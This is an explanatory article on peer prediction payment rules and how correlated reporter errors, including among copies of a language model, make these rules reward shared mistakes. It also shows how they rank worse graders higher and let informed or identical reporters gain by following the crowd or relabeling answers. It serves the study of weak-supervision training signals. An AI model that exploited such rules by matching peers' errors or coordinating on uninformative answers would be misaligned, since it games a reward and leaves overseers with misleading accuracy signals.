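# How peer agreement rewards shared errors when reporters' noise is correlated

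## How reporters are paid for agreeing with each other

Peer prediction is a family of rules for paying people, or scoring AI models, when nobody can check their answers. A reporter (the person or model that answers) earns an amount that depends on how their answer compares with other reporters' answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005, and it is usually applied to product reviews, image labels and peer-graded coursework. Recent work applies the same rules to language models. Two people who look at the same thing tend to give related answers, so agreement is some evidence that both of them looked, but it is also evidence of anything else they have in common, including mistakes.

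In a large online course, the staff may be unable to read every essay, so students grade each other's work. Each essay is a task with a true quality $Y$, pass or fail, which the platform never observes. Two students read the essay, and each reaches her own conclusion about its quality, called her signal ($X_1$ for the first student and $X_2$ for the second). Each student then submits a report, which may differ from her signal. The platform receives only the reports and must calculate a payment (money, points, or part of a course grade) from them.

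Language models fit the same description. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), several models answer a question that the evaluator may be unable to grade. A separate and possibly much weaker model estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another's. The model whose answer was read receives the increase in log-probability as its reward. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a related scheme, in which models answer in turn and each response gets a training weight according to how informative it is about the group's final answer.

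Throughout this literature, a truthful report is a report of one's own signal, whether or not the signal is correct. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use one symbol for a reporter's evaluation and another for the object's true quality, and they define truthful reporting using only the evaluation. Qiu and colleagues define an honest model as one that gives its own private answer. A student who misjudges a good essay and reports "fail" has therefore reported truthfully, while one who thinks the essay fails but types "pass" to match the crowd has not, even if "pass" happens to be right. The theorems below are about truthfulness in this sense, and concluding that truthful reports are correct requires a further assumption about where the signals come from.

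### Output agreement

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays two reporters when their reports on the same task match. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, traces it to the ESP game, a 2004 computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish in which two strangers see the same image and score when their labels match. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but doubts that her partner will does better to type "lynx". *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016) reports that actual players behaved similarly, giving the most common tags even when these described the image poorly. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, showed that the rule elicits common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows and knows that the others know, but not private knowledge.

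The rest of this section uses an example from *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016). Two reporters each receive one of two signals, which can be read as "pass" and "fail", with the following joint probabilities.

| | Second student sees pass | Second student sees fail |
|---|---|---|
| First student sees pass | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| First student sees fail | 0.15 | 0.30 |

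Two students who report truthfully match on 70% of essays, but if both always type "pass", they match on every essay without having to read any.

An equilibrium is a set of reporting strategies, one for each reporter, in which nobody can raise her own expected payment by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. With the table above, truthful reporting is an equilibrium of output agreement. If a student sees a fail, the probability that her peer also saw a fail is 0.30/0.45, or two thirds, so reporting "fail" gives her the best chance of a match. The problem is that "always pass" is also an equilibrium, because no other report matches a peer who always reports "pass", and it pays 1 per essay, while truthful reporting pays 0.7 on average.

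When the split between passing and failing essays is more lopsided, truthful reporting is no longer an equilibrium. Suppose nine essays in ten deserve a pass and each student judges correctly four times in five, with independent mistakes. If a student thinks an essay fails, the probability that her peer thinks it passes is 0.62, so she should type "pass".

Multiple equilibria also arise under payment rules other than output agreement. When payment depends only on reports, and peers ignore the essay when reporting, reading it cannot help anyone predict their reports. Every peer prediction rule therefore has at least one equilibrium in which the reports carry no information. For two reporters and a single yes-or-no task, Jurca and Faltings showed in 2005, as Shnayder and colleagues recount, that any rule that asks only for signals and makes truthful reporting an equilibrium also has an uninformative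 equilibrium that pays more. A designer can still hope to make the truthful equilibrium the best-paid one, but that takes more than one task.

### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed measuring how often two reporters agree across different tasks. If two students grade unrelated essays, agreement between their grades reflects only how often they give the same grades, not anything about the essays. Their rule, the bonus-penalty payment, pays reporters for agreement on a shared task minus agreement across separate tasks.

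Shnayder and colleagues work through an example with four essays. The first student grades A and B, and the second grades B, C and D.

| Essay | First student's report | Second student's report | Use in the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fail | | penalty |
| B | pass | pass | bonus |
| C | | fail | penalty |
| D | | pass | penalty |

The two students' reports on essay B match, which earns each a bonus of 1. The platform calculates the penalty by comparing the first student's report on A ("fail") with the second student's reports on C and D. It matches one of the two, so the penalty is 0.5 on average, and each student receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for essay B. If both had reported "pass" on every essay, the bonus and penalty would both be 1, and the payment would be zero. Students who toss coins also earn zero on average, even if the coins are weighted to give the right proportion of passes, because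 their tosses agree no more often on the same essay than on different ones.

For truthful reporters with the joint probabilities above, the expected payment per shared essay is

$$0.70 - (0.55^2 + 0.45^2) = 0.70 - 0.505 = 0.195.$$

The 0.55 and 0.45 are the overall frequencies of "pass" and "fail". The calculation relies on the essays being alike in advance and on students not knowing which essays will count as bonus and which as penalty. If they knew, they could match on the bonus essays and differ on the penalty essays.

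"Always pass" is still an equilibrium here, because every strategy earns exactly zero against a peer who never varies. But the equilibria now rank differently. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that if each reporter who makes an effort judges better than a coin flip, careful work followed by truthful reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays anyone more. They also showed that this is essentially the only equilibrium left if there is any chance, however small, of a trusted and competent reporter on each task.

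### More than two signals

The bonus-penalty payment runs into trouble when the grades go from one to five. A student who gives an essay a one has reason to think her peer may have given it a two. Write the excess of joint over chance probability as

$$\Delta(a,b) = P(a,b) - P(a)\,P(b),$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the first reporter's signal is $a$ and the second's is $b$. For neighbouring grades $\Delta(1,2)$ is positive. Two students who agree to write "one" for both ones and twos then collect $\Delta(1,2) + \Delta(2,1)$ on top of what truthful reporting would earn them, and the platform loses the distinction.

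The payment requires that when one reporter sees a signal, another reporter becomes less likely than before to see any different signal. This condition often fails in practice. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments on 104 questions from 17 online courses and found that it held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

Correlated agreement changes which reports count as a match. The platform builds a scoring matrix $S$, with $S(a,b) = 1$ where $\Delta(a,b)$ is positive and 0 elsewhere. For essay grades from one to five, where neighbouring grades tend to occur together, this might give $S(a,b) = 1$ whenever $|a-b| \le 1$. A three would then match a two, a three or a four, and a one would match only a one or a two.

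Each reporter's payment is still the score on a shared task minus the score across separate tasks. Reports of one and two now count as agreeing, so reporters gain nothing by merging them.

No strategy has a higher expected payment than truthful reporting. The expected payment is a sum of entries of $\Delta$, each multiplied by 0 or 1 depending on how the reporters translate signals into reports. Truthful reporting multiplies every positive entry by 1 and all the others by 0, which gives the largest possible total. A reporter who ignores her signal has an expected payment of zero, because her payment adds up whole rows or columns of $\Delta$, each of which sums to zero.

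If "ape" and "monkey" go together with exactly the same set of labels, the rule cannot distinguish them, and a reporter who always writes "ape" for either earns as much as a truthful one. The platform also has to know the signs of $\Delta$. It can estimate them from the reports, using estimates from one half of the tasks to score the other half, but truthful reporting is then best only up to a small error that shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

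### Payments as estimates of mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, found a common account of these rules. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In bits it is

$$I(X_1;X_2) = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

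Mutual information compares the same quantities as $\Delta$, but uses a ratio instead of a difference. It is zero when the two variables are independent. For the two students it is about 0.115 bits, which is small compared with the roughly 0.99 bits of uncertainty in each student's verdict.

Mutual information obeys the data processing inequality. If someone computes $R_1$ from $X_1$ alone, perhaps with added randomness, then $I(R_1;X_2) \le I(X_1;X_2)$. Processing a signal can reduce the information it carries about something else but cannot increase it. Kong and Schoenebeck observed that a reporting strategy is a form of processing. Typing "pass" for everything, softening some of the fails and guessing when tired are all ways of computing a report from a signal. If a platform could pay each reporter the mutual information between her report and a peer's, truthful reporting would therefore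 be a best choice whatever the peer does, which is a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium gives.

The argument works for any measure that is zero for independent reports and obeys the inequality. One such measure is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $\Delta$. For the two students that sum is 0.39, and half of it is 0.195, the bonus-penalty payment worked out earlier. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that the payment under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is always half this measure when both reporters are truthful. When one of them is not, the payment can be lower than half the measure but not higher. Because of this gap, truthfulness under the bonus-penalty payment is an equilibrium but not the best strategy against every peer. If a student's peer always types the opposite of what he sees, the student earns more by doing the same.

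Qiu and colleagues' language-model score is another example. It measures how much seeing one answer raises the log-probability a model gives to another. The average gain equals the mutual information between the two answers if the model's probabilities are correct. Qiu and colleagues show that answering honestly is then an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff, assuming that all the models share the same prior beliefs about how their answers relate.

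### The determinant, and how many tasks it takes

The platform does not know $P(a,b)$, though. It has reports on a handful of essays, and the incentive is exact only if the payment computed from those reports equals the intended measure on average. No payment can meet this condition for Shannon's mutual information, which uses a logarithm. With $k$ tasks, the expected value of any payment is a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in the probabilities, and the logarithmic formula is not a polynomial.

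Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, got round this with a different measure, determinant mutual information, which is the absolute value of the determinant of the table of joint probabilities. With two signals, 1 and 0, it is

$$|P(1,1)\,P(0,0) - P(1,0)\,P(0,1)|,$$

and this works out to the size of the ordinary covariance, $|E[X_1X_2] - E[X_1]E[X_2]|$. The two students score 0.40 × 0.30 − 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0975.

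To turn this into a payment, the platform splits the tasks into two groups and tallies how often each pair of reports occurred in each group. The payment is the product of the two tallies' determinants. Each determinant is proportional on average to the determinant of the true table, and the groups are independent, so the average payment is proportional to the square of the true determinant. In Kong's illustration, two reporters answer 11 yes-or-no questions, and the tallies have determinants −6 and −4, so the payment is 24. The reporters mostly disagreed but still earn a positive amount, because steady disagreement is as informative as steady agreement.

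Careless or strategic reporting reduces the expected payment. Suppose a student types "pass" with probability $x$ when she sees a pass, and "fail" with probability $y$ when she sees a fail. Her reports then multiply the determinant by $x + y - 1$, and the expected payment by the square of that. If she reports one fail in five as a pass and is otherwise truthful, she can expect 64% of the truthful payment. If she types "pass" every time, her expected payment is zero. The only misreporting that doesn't reduce it is swapping "pass" and "fail" on every task.

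Four tasks are enough for two signals, and *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) shows that no rule can use fewer if it must never reward garbling and must pay zero for independent reports, whatever the joint probabilities. With three tasks or fewer, the only measure that meets these conditions is zero everywhere. With four or five tasks and two signals, the only nonzero measure that meets them is the squared determinant, apart from changes of scale. At six tasks, others also qualify. If the number of tasks may vary at random, a different measure needs fewer than three on average. The bonus-penalty payment needs only three tasks because it assumes that the reporters' signals agree more often than they would by chance.

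Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, extended the count to $n$ signals, where $2n$ tasks are necessary and sufficient. Kong also showed that if one reporter gives up to five stars and the other says yes or no, a rule that meets these requirements must pay the five-star reporter zero on average. With three or more signals, the determinant can be zero even when the signals are related, so some informative reporters earn nothing.

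Lehmann reviewed more than 25 peer prediction rules and found limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful, mainly because respondents cannot follow how their reports determine their payments.

### What ties the payment to the truth

The data processing argument never mentions $Y$. It makes truthful reporting pay, but the payment measures a relation between two students, and the platform wanted to know about the essay. The usual bridge is an assumption called conditional independence:

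$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid y) = P(x_1 \mid y)\,P(x_2 \mid y).$$

The two students' signals are related only through the essay's true quality, so once that quality is fixed, learning that one student got it wrong doesn't help predict whether the other did. Kong's 2019 paper states this assumption for students who grade essays as good, okay or fail.

Under conditional independence the second student's signal is, as far as the first student is concerned, a processed copy of $Y$. The data processing inequality then gives

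$$I(X_1;X_2) \le I(X_1;Y),$$

so what a student earns for agreeing with her peer cannot exceed the information her signal carries about the truth. The running example can be filled in to show the size of the gap. Suppose 57.9% of essays deserve a pass and each student judges correctly with probability 0.816, independently of the other. These figures reproduce the table of joint probabilities above, up to rounding. Each student's signal then carries about 0.30 bits about the essay's quality, against the 0.115 bits it carries about the other student's signal.

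For the determinant, the relation is an equation. The first student scores about 0.154 against the true quality, and her peer's noise multiplies this by 0.632, which gives the earlier 0.0975. The multiplier depends only on the peer, so a careless peer lowers pay in the same proportion for everyone he is compared with. Kong proved that with at least three informative reporters, differences in expected pay are proportional to differences in how well each one tracks the truth. A platform with enough essays could therefore rank its graders correctly without marking any essays itself, as long as the graders' mistakes have no common source.

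## What the payment counts when errors are shared

Students who learned a subject from the same lectures tend to misjudge the same essays. If the lecturer got a date wrong, every grader in the class will mark down an essay that gets it right. Their signals are then no longer independent given the essay's true quality, and a student can earn more for agreeing with her peer than her signal is worth as evidence about the essay. The chain rule for mutual information shows the source of the extra payment.

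### Three parts of the payment

Suppose the platform pays each student the mutual information between her report and a peer's, and both students report truthfully. The first student's signal carries some information about the peer's signal and the essay's quality taken together. One can add up that total starting with the quality or starting with the peer, and the answer has to be the same:

$$I(X_1;Y) + I(X_1;X_2\mid Y) = I(X_1;X_2) + I(X_1;Y\mid X_2).$$

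Moving one term across gives the payment:

$$I(X_1;X_2) = I(X_1;Y) + I(X_1;X_2\mid Y) - I(X_1;Y\mid X_2).$$

The bar means "for someone who already knows". Each term is an average gain in log-probability, like Qiu and colleagues' language-model score, and Kong and Schoenebeck proved that this also holds when the forecaster already knows something else. So:

- $I(X_1;Y)$ is the student's information about the truth. It measures how much her verdict helps someone who starts with no other evidence to predict the essay's quality.
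- $I(X_1;X_2\mid Y)$ is shared error. It measures how much her verdict helps someone who already knows the essay's true quality to predict her peer's verdict. Only a link between the two students' mistakes can help with that.
- $I(X_1;Y\mid X_2)$ is the information about the truth that she has and her peer lacks. It measures how much her verdict helps someone who has already heard the peer to predict the quality.

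The payment therefore equals her information about the truth, plus the error she shares with her peer, minus what she knows about the truth that her peer doesn't. The subtraction is awkward for the platform because it removes what makes a second opinion worth having, which is the information it adds to the first.

Written out, the shared-error term is

$$I(X_1;X_2\mid Y) = \sum_{x_1,x_2,y} P(x_1,x_2,y)\,\log_2\frac{P(x_1,x_2\mid y)}{P(x_1\mid y)\,P(x_2\mid y)}.$$

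If the students' errors are independent, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the whole term is 0. The payment is then at most $I(X_1;Y)$, as before. If the errors are related, this bound may not hold.

### Two students who are right 80% of the time

Suppose half of all essays deserve a pass and each of two students judges correctly 80% of the time. On a fraction $c$ of the essays, a single random draw decides whether both students get it right or both get it wrong. On the rest, each student has her own draw. Changing $c$ affects only how often their mistakes coincide, because each student's accuracy stays at 80%.

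Both students are wrong on a fraction $0.04 + 0.16c$ of the essays, and they agree on $0.68 + 0.32c$. Each passes half the essays whatever $c$ is, so chance agreement is always 0.50 and the bonus-penalty payment is $0.18 + 0.32c$. Because passes and fails are equally common, the mutual information is $1 - H(a)$, where $a$ is the agreement rate and $H(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$.

| | $c = 0$ | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 1$ |
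|---|---|---|---|
| Students agree | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| Both are wrong | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| Bonus-penalty payment | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Information about the truth (bits) | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Plus shared error | 0 | 0.153 | 0.722 |
| Minus information the peer lacks | 0.182 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.096 | 0.366 | 1.000 |
| What both reports together reveal about the truth | 0.461 | 0.343 | 0.278 |

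The mutual information rises more than tenfold from the left column to the right, although neither student judges essays any better. When all noise is shared, 0.722 of the 1 bit is shared error. The bottom row shows $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$, the quantity the platform cares about. It falls by 40% as the payment rises, because a second student who repeats the first one's mistakes adds nothing to the first student's report.

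The bonus-penalty payment splits more simply. Kong and Schoenebeck noted that it is essentially the covariance between two reporters' answers. With a pass coded as 1 and a fail as 0, it is exactly twice the covariance, and the covariance has a part that runs through the truth and a part that doesn't:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(E[X_1\mid Y],\,E[X_2\mid Y]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2\mid Y)\big] = 0.09 + 0.16c.$$

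Doubling this gives 0.18 for tracking the truth, whatever the value of $c$, and $0.32c$ for making the same mistakes. When errors are fully correlated ($c = 1$), 64% of each student's pay is for shared mistakes.

"Shared error" is a slightly loose name for $I(X_1;X_2\mid Y)$, which is positive whenever the errors are related in any way. Suppose the two students are still right 80% of the time each but are never wrong about the same essay. They then agree on 60% of essays, and whenever they agree they are right. Their reports together provide 0.6 bits about the truth, more than those of any pair in the table, so a course should want graders like these. But their bonus-penalty payment is 0.10, less than any pair in the table receives. The shared-error term is 0.073 bits, but the deduction for what the peer lacks has grown to 0.322, so the mutual information is only 0.029.

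The platform can't fix this by analyzing the same two students' reports more closely. With $c = 0.5$, the students agree on 84% of essays and each passes half of them. Two students who were right 91% of the time and made independent mistakes would produce the same table of joint probabilities. Any rule that computes payments only from the two students' reports must therefore pay both pairs the same on average, even though the correlated pair is wrong more than twice as often. Adding reporters doesn't help in the fully correlated case either, because a thousand graders who share every mistake produce the same pattern of reports as a thousand who never make one.

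### Constant bias and bias that varies by task

The bonus-penalty payment does remove one kind of shared bias. Suppose the students' errors are otherwise independent, but both students are lenient. Each one, working alone, passes four out of five of the essays she would otherwise have failed. They now agree on 83% of essays, almost the same as the students in the middle column of the table. But each of them passes 90% of all essays, so their grades on two unrelated essays would match 82% of the time. The payment is the difference between the unrounded rates, about 0.007, compared with 0.34 for the students in the middle column.

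The penalty cancels this kind of leniency because the leniency is the same on every essay. The two lenient students are not paid for their shared errors, but the grades they give don't change, and they are still both wrong on 35% of essays.

The payment rewards shared bias that depends on the essay. If both students pass confident writing and fail clumsy writing, regardless of the argument, their grades match on the shared essay but not reliably across different essays. The bonus rises while the penalty stays at 0.50. The payment therefore rewards agreement caused by style in the same way as agreement caused by quality.

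Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, give an extreme case in which graders base their reports on the first word of the essay. If the first words split the essays in half and are unrelated to quality, two such graders always agree and each earns 0.50, as much as members of the fully correlated crowd. Their reports contain zero information about the truth and 1 bit of shared error. These graders deliberately choose an easy shared cue, but Frongillo and colleagues point out that well-meaning reporters also see many details of a task, such as its category or difficulty, and that these details influence how they turn an experience into a signal.

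For numerical answers the distinction can be made precise. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight language models for quantities that one can only estimate, and measured each error on a logarithmic scale. They wrote the error of answer $k$ to question $j$ as

$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk},$$

where $\mu$ is the model's overall bias, $c_j$ is the further error that all its answers to question $j$ have in common, and $u_{jk}$ is what is left over in a single answer. (This $c_j$ is an error on one question, unrelated to the fraction $c$ above.) Now take two answers from the same model to each question and compute their covariance across questions. Since $\mu$ is a constant, it drops out. The leftovers are independent, so they drop out too. The covariance that remains is the variance of $\log y_j + c_j$,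 the true answer plus the question-level error, and a payment based on it has no means of separating the two.

Fortuna and Bertalanič ran into the same limit with a related correction, a linear recalibration fitted on questions with known answers. It removed the overall bias but not the errors on individual questions. Different models also partly share those errors, which had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 between models after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed all the models' shared tendency to pull estimates toward middling magnitudes.

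Their results also show that "independent" can mean two things. They found that, for a given question, one model's answers scatter independently around that model's own average. Peer prediction assumes conditional independence given the truth, across the whole set of tasks. In that sense the answers are heavily dependent, because the model's average is off by a different amount on each question, and two samples from the model on the same question both include that error.

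### Inaccurate reporters earn more and stay

Suppose one more student joins the fully correlated crowd, and she is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of everyone else's. Her verdict provides 0.714 bits of information about an essay's quality, compared with 0.278 for a crowd member's. The bonus-penalty payments are as follows.

| Pair | Agreement | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|
| Two crowd members | 100% | 0.50 |
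| Accurate student and crowd member | 77% | 0.27 |
| Two accurate students with independent errors | 90.5% | 0.405 |

She earns 0.27 because the crowd is wrong on a fifth of the essays and she is usually right on those. In terms of mutual information, she gets 0.222 bits. That is her 0.714 bits about the truth, plus nothing for shared error, minus 0.492 bits for what she knows and the crowd doesn't. Perfect accuracy would raise her payment only to 0.30, because she would still agree with the crowd on 80% of the essays.

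The payments rank people wrongly because the crowd's errors are correlated, and low accuracy alone would not cause this. If the crowd members' errors were independent, they would earn 0.18 from each other and the more accurate reporter would still earn 0.27 from them, so the payments would rank everyone correctly. The crowd members earn more than she does once more than 28% of the essays have shared noise.

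A platform that uses the payments to decide whom to keep will then keep the less accurate students. When it pairs students at random from a large pool, the accurate ones earn more than the rest only if they already make up more than 63% of the pool. Below that share, each round of dropping the lowest earners removes accurate students and makes the next round worse for the accurate ones who remain.

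The best evidence on how often this happens with human forecasters is fairly encouraging. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) scored forecasters against one another on 14 datasets, using five peer prediction rules that included correlated agreement and the determinant rule, and then checked the scores against what happened. They measured error with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 and is 0.5 for someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question. Across the datasets, the top 5% of forecasters by peer score had an average error of about 0.3, compared with about 0.45 for all forecasters. Averaging only the forecasts of people with the best peer scores was usually more accurate than averaging everyone's.

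One dataset of 90 questions was an exception of the kind expected from the example, though shared error is only one possible cause. The majority was right on 62% of the questions, and the selected forecasters did worse than the plain average under all five rules, with errors of 0.52 to 0.54 against 0.47. Answering 50% to every question would have given a lower error than theirs. A weak majority isn't enough to produce this result, since on another dataset the majority was right only 58% of the time and four of the five rules still improved on the average.

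Wang and colleagues think conditional independence probably didn't hold strictly in any of these datasets, so the scores evidently work despite some correlation. They advise care where the violation is large, such as when forecasters discuss the questions beforehand or when machine predictors are trained on similar data with similar methods. Language models are often trained this way.

### Informed reporters have a reason to misreport

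So far everyone has reported truthfully. The accurate student has no reason to do otherwise if her own verdict is her only information. If she thinks an essay fails, there is a 77% chance that a crowd member thinks so too, so "fail" is her best report.

Now suppose she can also predict the crowd's verdict, perhaps because she took the same lectures and noticed the wrong date. If she reports that verdict instead of her own, her payment rises from 0.27 to 0.50, but her reports are right 80% of the time instead of 95%. Her reports change only on the 23% of essays where she and the crowd differ, which are where the platform most needs her own judgement, because she is right on 83% of them. Her predictions don't have to be perfect, either. In this example, she earns more by following a cue than by reporting her own judgement if the cue predicts the crowd's verdicts more than 77% of the time, equally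 well for passes and fails.

This is consistent with the truthfulness theorems, which assume that the possible reports match the possible signals. A student who knows both her own verdict and the crowd's has four possible signals but only two possible reports. Frongillo and colleagues studied that mismatch in a model where each grader privately forms a fine-grained impression of an essay and must report "high" or "low". Suppose a teacher using output agreement sets the cut-off for "high" slightly above the average essay. A grader whose impression falls just above the cut-off expects her peer's to fall below it, since the peer's impression is likely to be closer to the average, so she reports "low". This effectively raises the cut-off. Graders just above the new cut-off then reason the same way, and eventually everyone reports "low". The bonus-penalty payment is more stable, but in many cases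 it supports only one informative cut-off. That cut-off depends on how impressions are distributed, so a teacher can't choose a stricter one.

A form with more boxes would let the accurate student report both verdicts, but would give her little reason to. Write $A$ for her own verdict and $X_1$ for the crowd's, which she can see, and let $X_2$ be the report of the crowd member she is paired with. The chain rule gives

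$$I(A,X_1;X_2) = I(X_1;X_2) + I(A;X_2\mid X_1) = 1 + 0.$$

Once a reporter has given the crowd's opinion, her own adds nothing to her pay, so if reading the essay takes effort, she does better to skip it.

Qiu and colleagues offer a counterargument. They suggest that someone who gets a tricky problem right can often guess where other people will slip, so a well-informed answer should help a judge predict less informed ones, while a poorly informed answer can't help the judge predict well-informed ones. This argument has some merit when answers are free text. A reporter who understands the common mistake can explain both the right answer and the tempting wrong one, and by the equation above she need not earn less than the people who make the mistake. But she is still paid for her account of the mistake, and if she leaves it out and gives only the correct answer, she is back to 0.222 bits.

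No payment rule can remove the problem altogether. Waggoner and Chen proved that, without assumptions about who knows what, no rule can guarantee that reporters strictly prefer to reveal more than their common knowledge. In their proof, one reporter can distinguish two situations that look identical to everyone else but have different truthful answers. Her peers report the same thing in both situations, so the same reports pay her best in both. The truthful answer therefore cannot be her only best-paying report in both.

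### Whether truthful reports are enough

These rules do elicit truthful reports of signals, and a defender can say that they were only ever meant to do that. The data processing inequality holds for any joint distribution, so a student who has only her own signal cannot gain by misreporting it at any value of $c$, although some relabelings earn the same payment as the truth. The payment also doesn't cause the shared mistakes in a fixed group of students, because the same students would be wrong about the same essays if they graded unpaid and gave their honest opinions.

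Anyone who accepts the defence can no longer use the payments to measure accuracy. Kong's result that expected pay ranks graders by how well they track the truth depends on independent errors, and so do the corresponding results of Wang and colleagues for other rules. Even some conditions that seem to concern only the reporters' signals include this assumption. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) defines a "self-predicting" signal as one that raises the probability of the same signal in a peer by a larger factor than that of any other signal, where the peer's signal is independent given the ground truth. A platform that accepts the point about truthful reports can still pay people with these rules, but it can't use the payments to rank them, or train a model on the payments as if they recorded correct answers, unless it has separate reason to think the errors are independent.

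Adding reporters doesn't supply those grounds. Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem for participants who hold different prior beliefs. If the priors of participants and judges all come from one population, and there are enough of both, honest answering is approximately an equilibrium. Differing priors matter less in a large, varied pool, because a lie tailored to one judge's beliefs won't work on the rest. But a larger sample doesn't correct a mistake that the whole population makes, because the added reporters make it too.

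The defence also assumes that each reporter's signal is fixed, but people choose how to form their opinions, and training changes how a model forms its own. The accurate student could study from the crowd's notes until she judges essays as the crowd does. She would then be wrong four times as often, but her pay would rise from 0.27 to 0.50, and she would still be reporting truthfully.

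## Why identical copies lose the strict reason to report truthfully

Two runs of one language model on the same question, with the same random seed, give the same answer. People who studied together agree less completely than this. Identical copies therefore receive the same signal on every task and follow the same reporting rule. Truthful reporting is still an equilibrium among them, and giving one fixed answer to everything still earns no reward. But truthful reporting loses its strict advantage, because some other consistent ways of answering earn the same reward and some earn more.

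### Pay depends only on how often each answer appears

When both copies submit the same report $R$, seeing one report removes all uncertainty about the other. Their mutual information is therefore the whole of that uncertainty:

$$I(R;R) = H(R) = -\sum_r q_r \log_2 q_r,$$

where $q_r$ is the share of tasks on which the copies report $r$. $H(R)$ is the entropy of the report, which measures how unpredictable it is to someone who hasn't seen the task. For truthful copies, $R$ is the signal $X$, and the entropy splits in two:

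$$H(X) = I(X;Y) + H(X\mid Y).$$

The first part of the score is information about the true answer, and the second is noise. The term subtracted in the earlier three-part identity is zero here because neither copy has information that the other lacks. A bit of noise raises the score as much as a bit of information. If the true answer is "yes" half the time and the copies are equally likely to be wrong in either case, they score one bit whether they are right 100%, 80% or 50% of the time.

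The bonus-penalty payment behaves in the same way. Identical copies always match on a shared task, and they match across different tasks with probability $\sum_r q_r^2$, so each earns

$$1 - \sum_r q_r^2.$$

In both formulas, the true answer and the signal affect the payment only through the frequencies of the reports, so mistakes can raise it. Suppose the right answer is "yes" to nine questions in ten. Copies that are always right earn $1 - (0.9^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.18$. Copies of a worse model, which gets a random fifth of the questions wrong, say "yes" to 74% of all questions and earn 0.38. Both groups report truthfully, but the worse one earns more than twice as much because its shared mistakes make its answers more varied across questions.

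### Renaming the answers

Under any payment rule that obeys the data processing inequality, some relabelings pay the same as truthful reporting at every level of correlation, not just when reporters are identical. Swapping "yes" and "no" processes the signal, so it cannot raise the payment. Swapping them back is also processing and cannot raise it either, so the two payments must be equal. A reporter loses nothing by making the swap, even if no one else does. Aznag and colleagues showed that for two signals the inequality is equivalent to a pair of conditions, one of which is that swapping the labels leaves the payment unchanged.

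Correlated agreement can break some of these ties if the platform knows the scoring matrix in advance. Suppose two people label photographs as "ape", "monkey" or "leopard" and sometimes confuse apes and monkeys. The matrix on the left gives the joint probabilities of their signals, with the labels in that order, and subtracting chance agreement gives the matrix on the right.

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.15 & 0.10 & 0.05\\ 0.10 & 0.15 & 0.05\\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.30 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.06 & 0.01 & -0.07\\ 0.01 & 0.06 & -0.07\\ -0.07 & -0.07 & 0.14 \end{pmatrix}$$

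"Ape" and "monkey" occur together slightly more often than chance, so the platform counts them as a match. Truthful reporters collect all the positive entries of $\Delta$, which add up to 0.28.

Now suppose both people write "leopard" for every monkey and "monkey" for every leopard. The platform still counts "ape" and "monkey" as a match, but "monkey" now means a leopard, and apes and leopards go together less often than chance. The payment becomes

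$$0.06 + 0.06 + 0.14 - 0.07 - 0.07 = 0.12.$$

With the known matrix, people who relabel this way earn less. But the rule still scores "ape" and "monkey" the same, so two people who swap them, or who write "ape" for both, earn 0.28 as before. Shnayder and colleagues call such signals clustered, and they proved that for tables with this pattern, no scoring matrix makes truthful reporting score strictly higher than every alternative of this kind.

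Identical copies with the same label frequencies (30% ape, 30% monkey, 40% leopard) have a different $\Delta$:

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.21 & -0.09 & -0.12\\ -0.09 & 0.21 & -0.12\\ -0.12 & -0.12 & 0.24 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Two copies always see the same animal in a photograph, so every off-diagonal entry is negative. The scoring matrix therefore becomes the identity matrix, which counts only exact matches. Truthful copies earn $0.21 + 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.66$. There are five other ways to assign the three names to the animals, and copies that both use the same one also earn 0.66, because their reports match just as often.

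| What both reporters do | Two people, known matrix | Two people, matrix learned from reports | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report truthfully | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Swap "ape" and "monkey" | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Swap "monkey" and "leopard" | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Write "ape" for apes and monkeys | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Write "ape" for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

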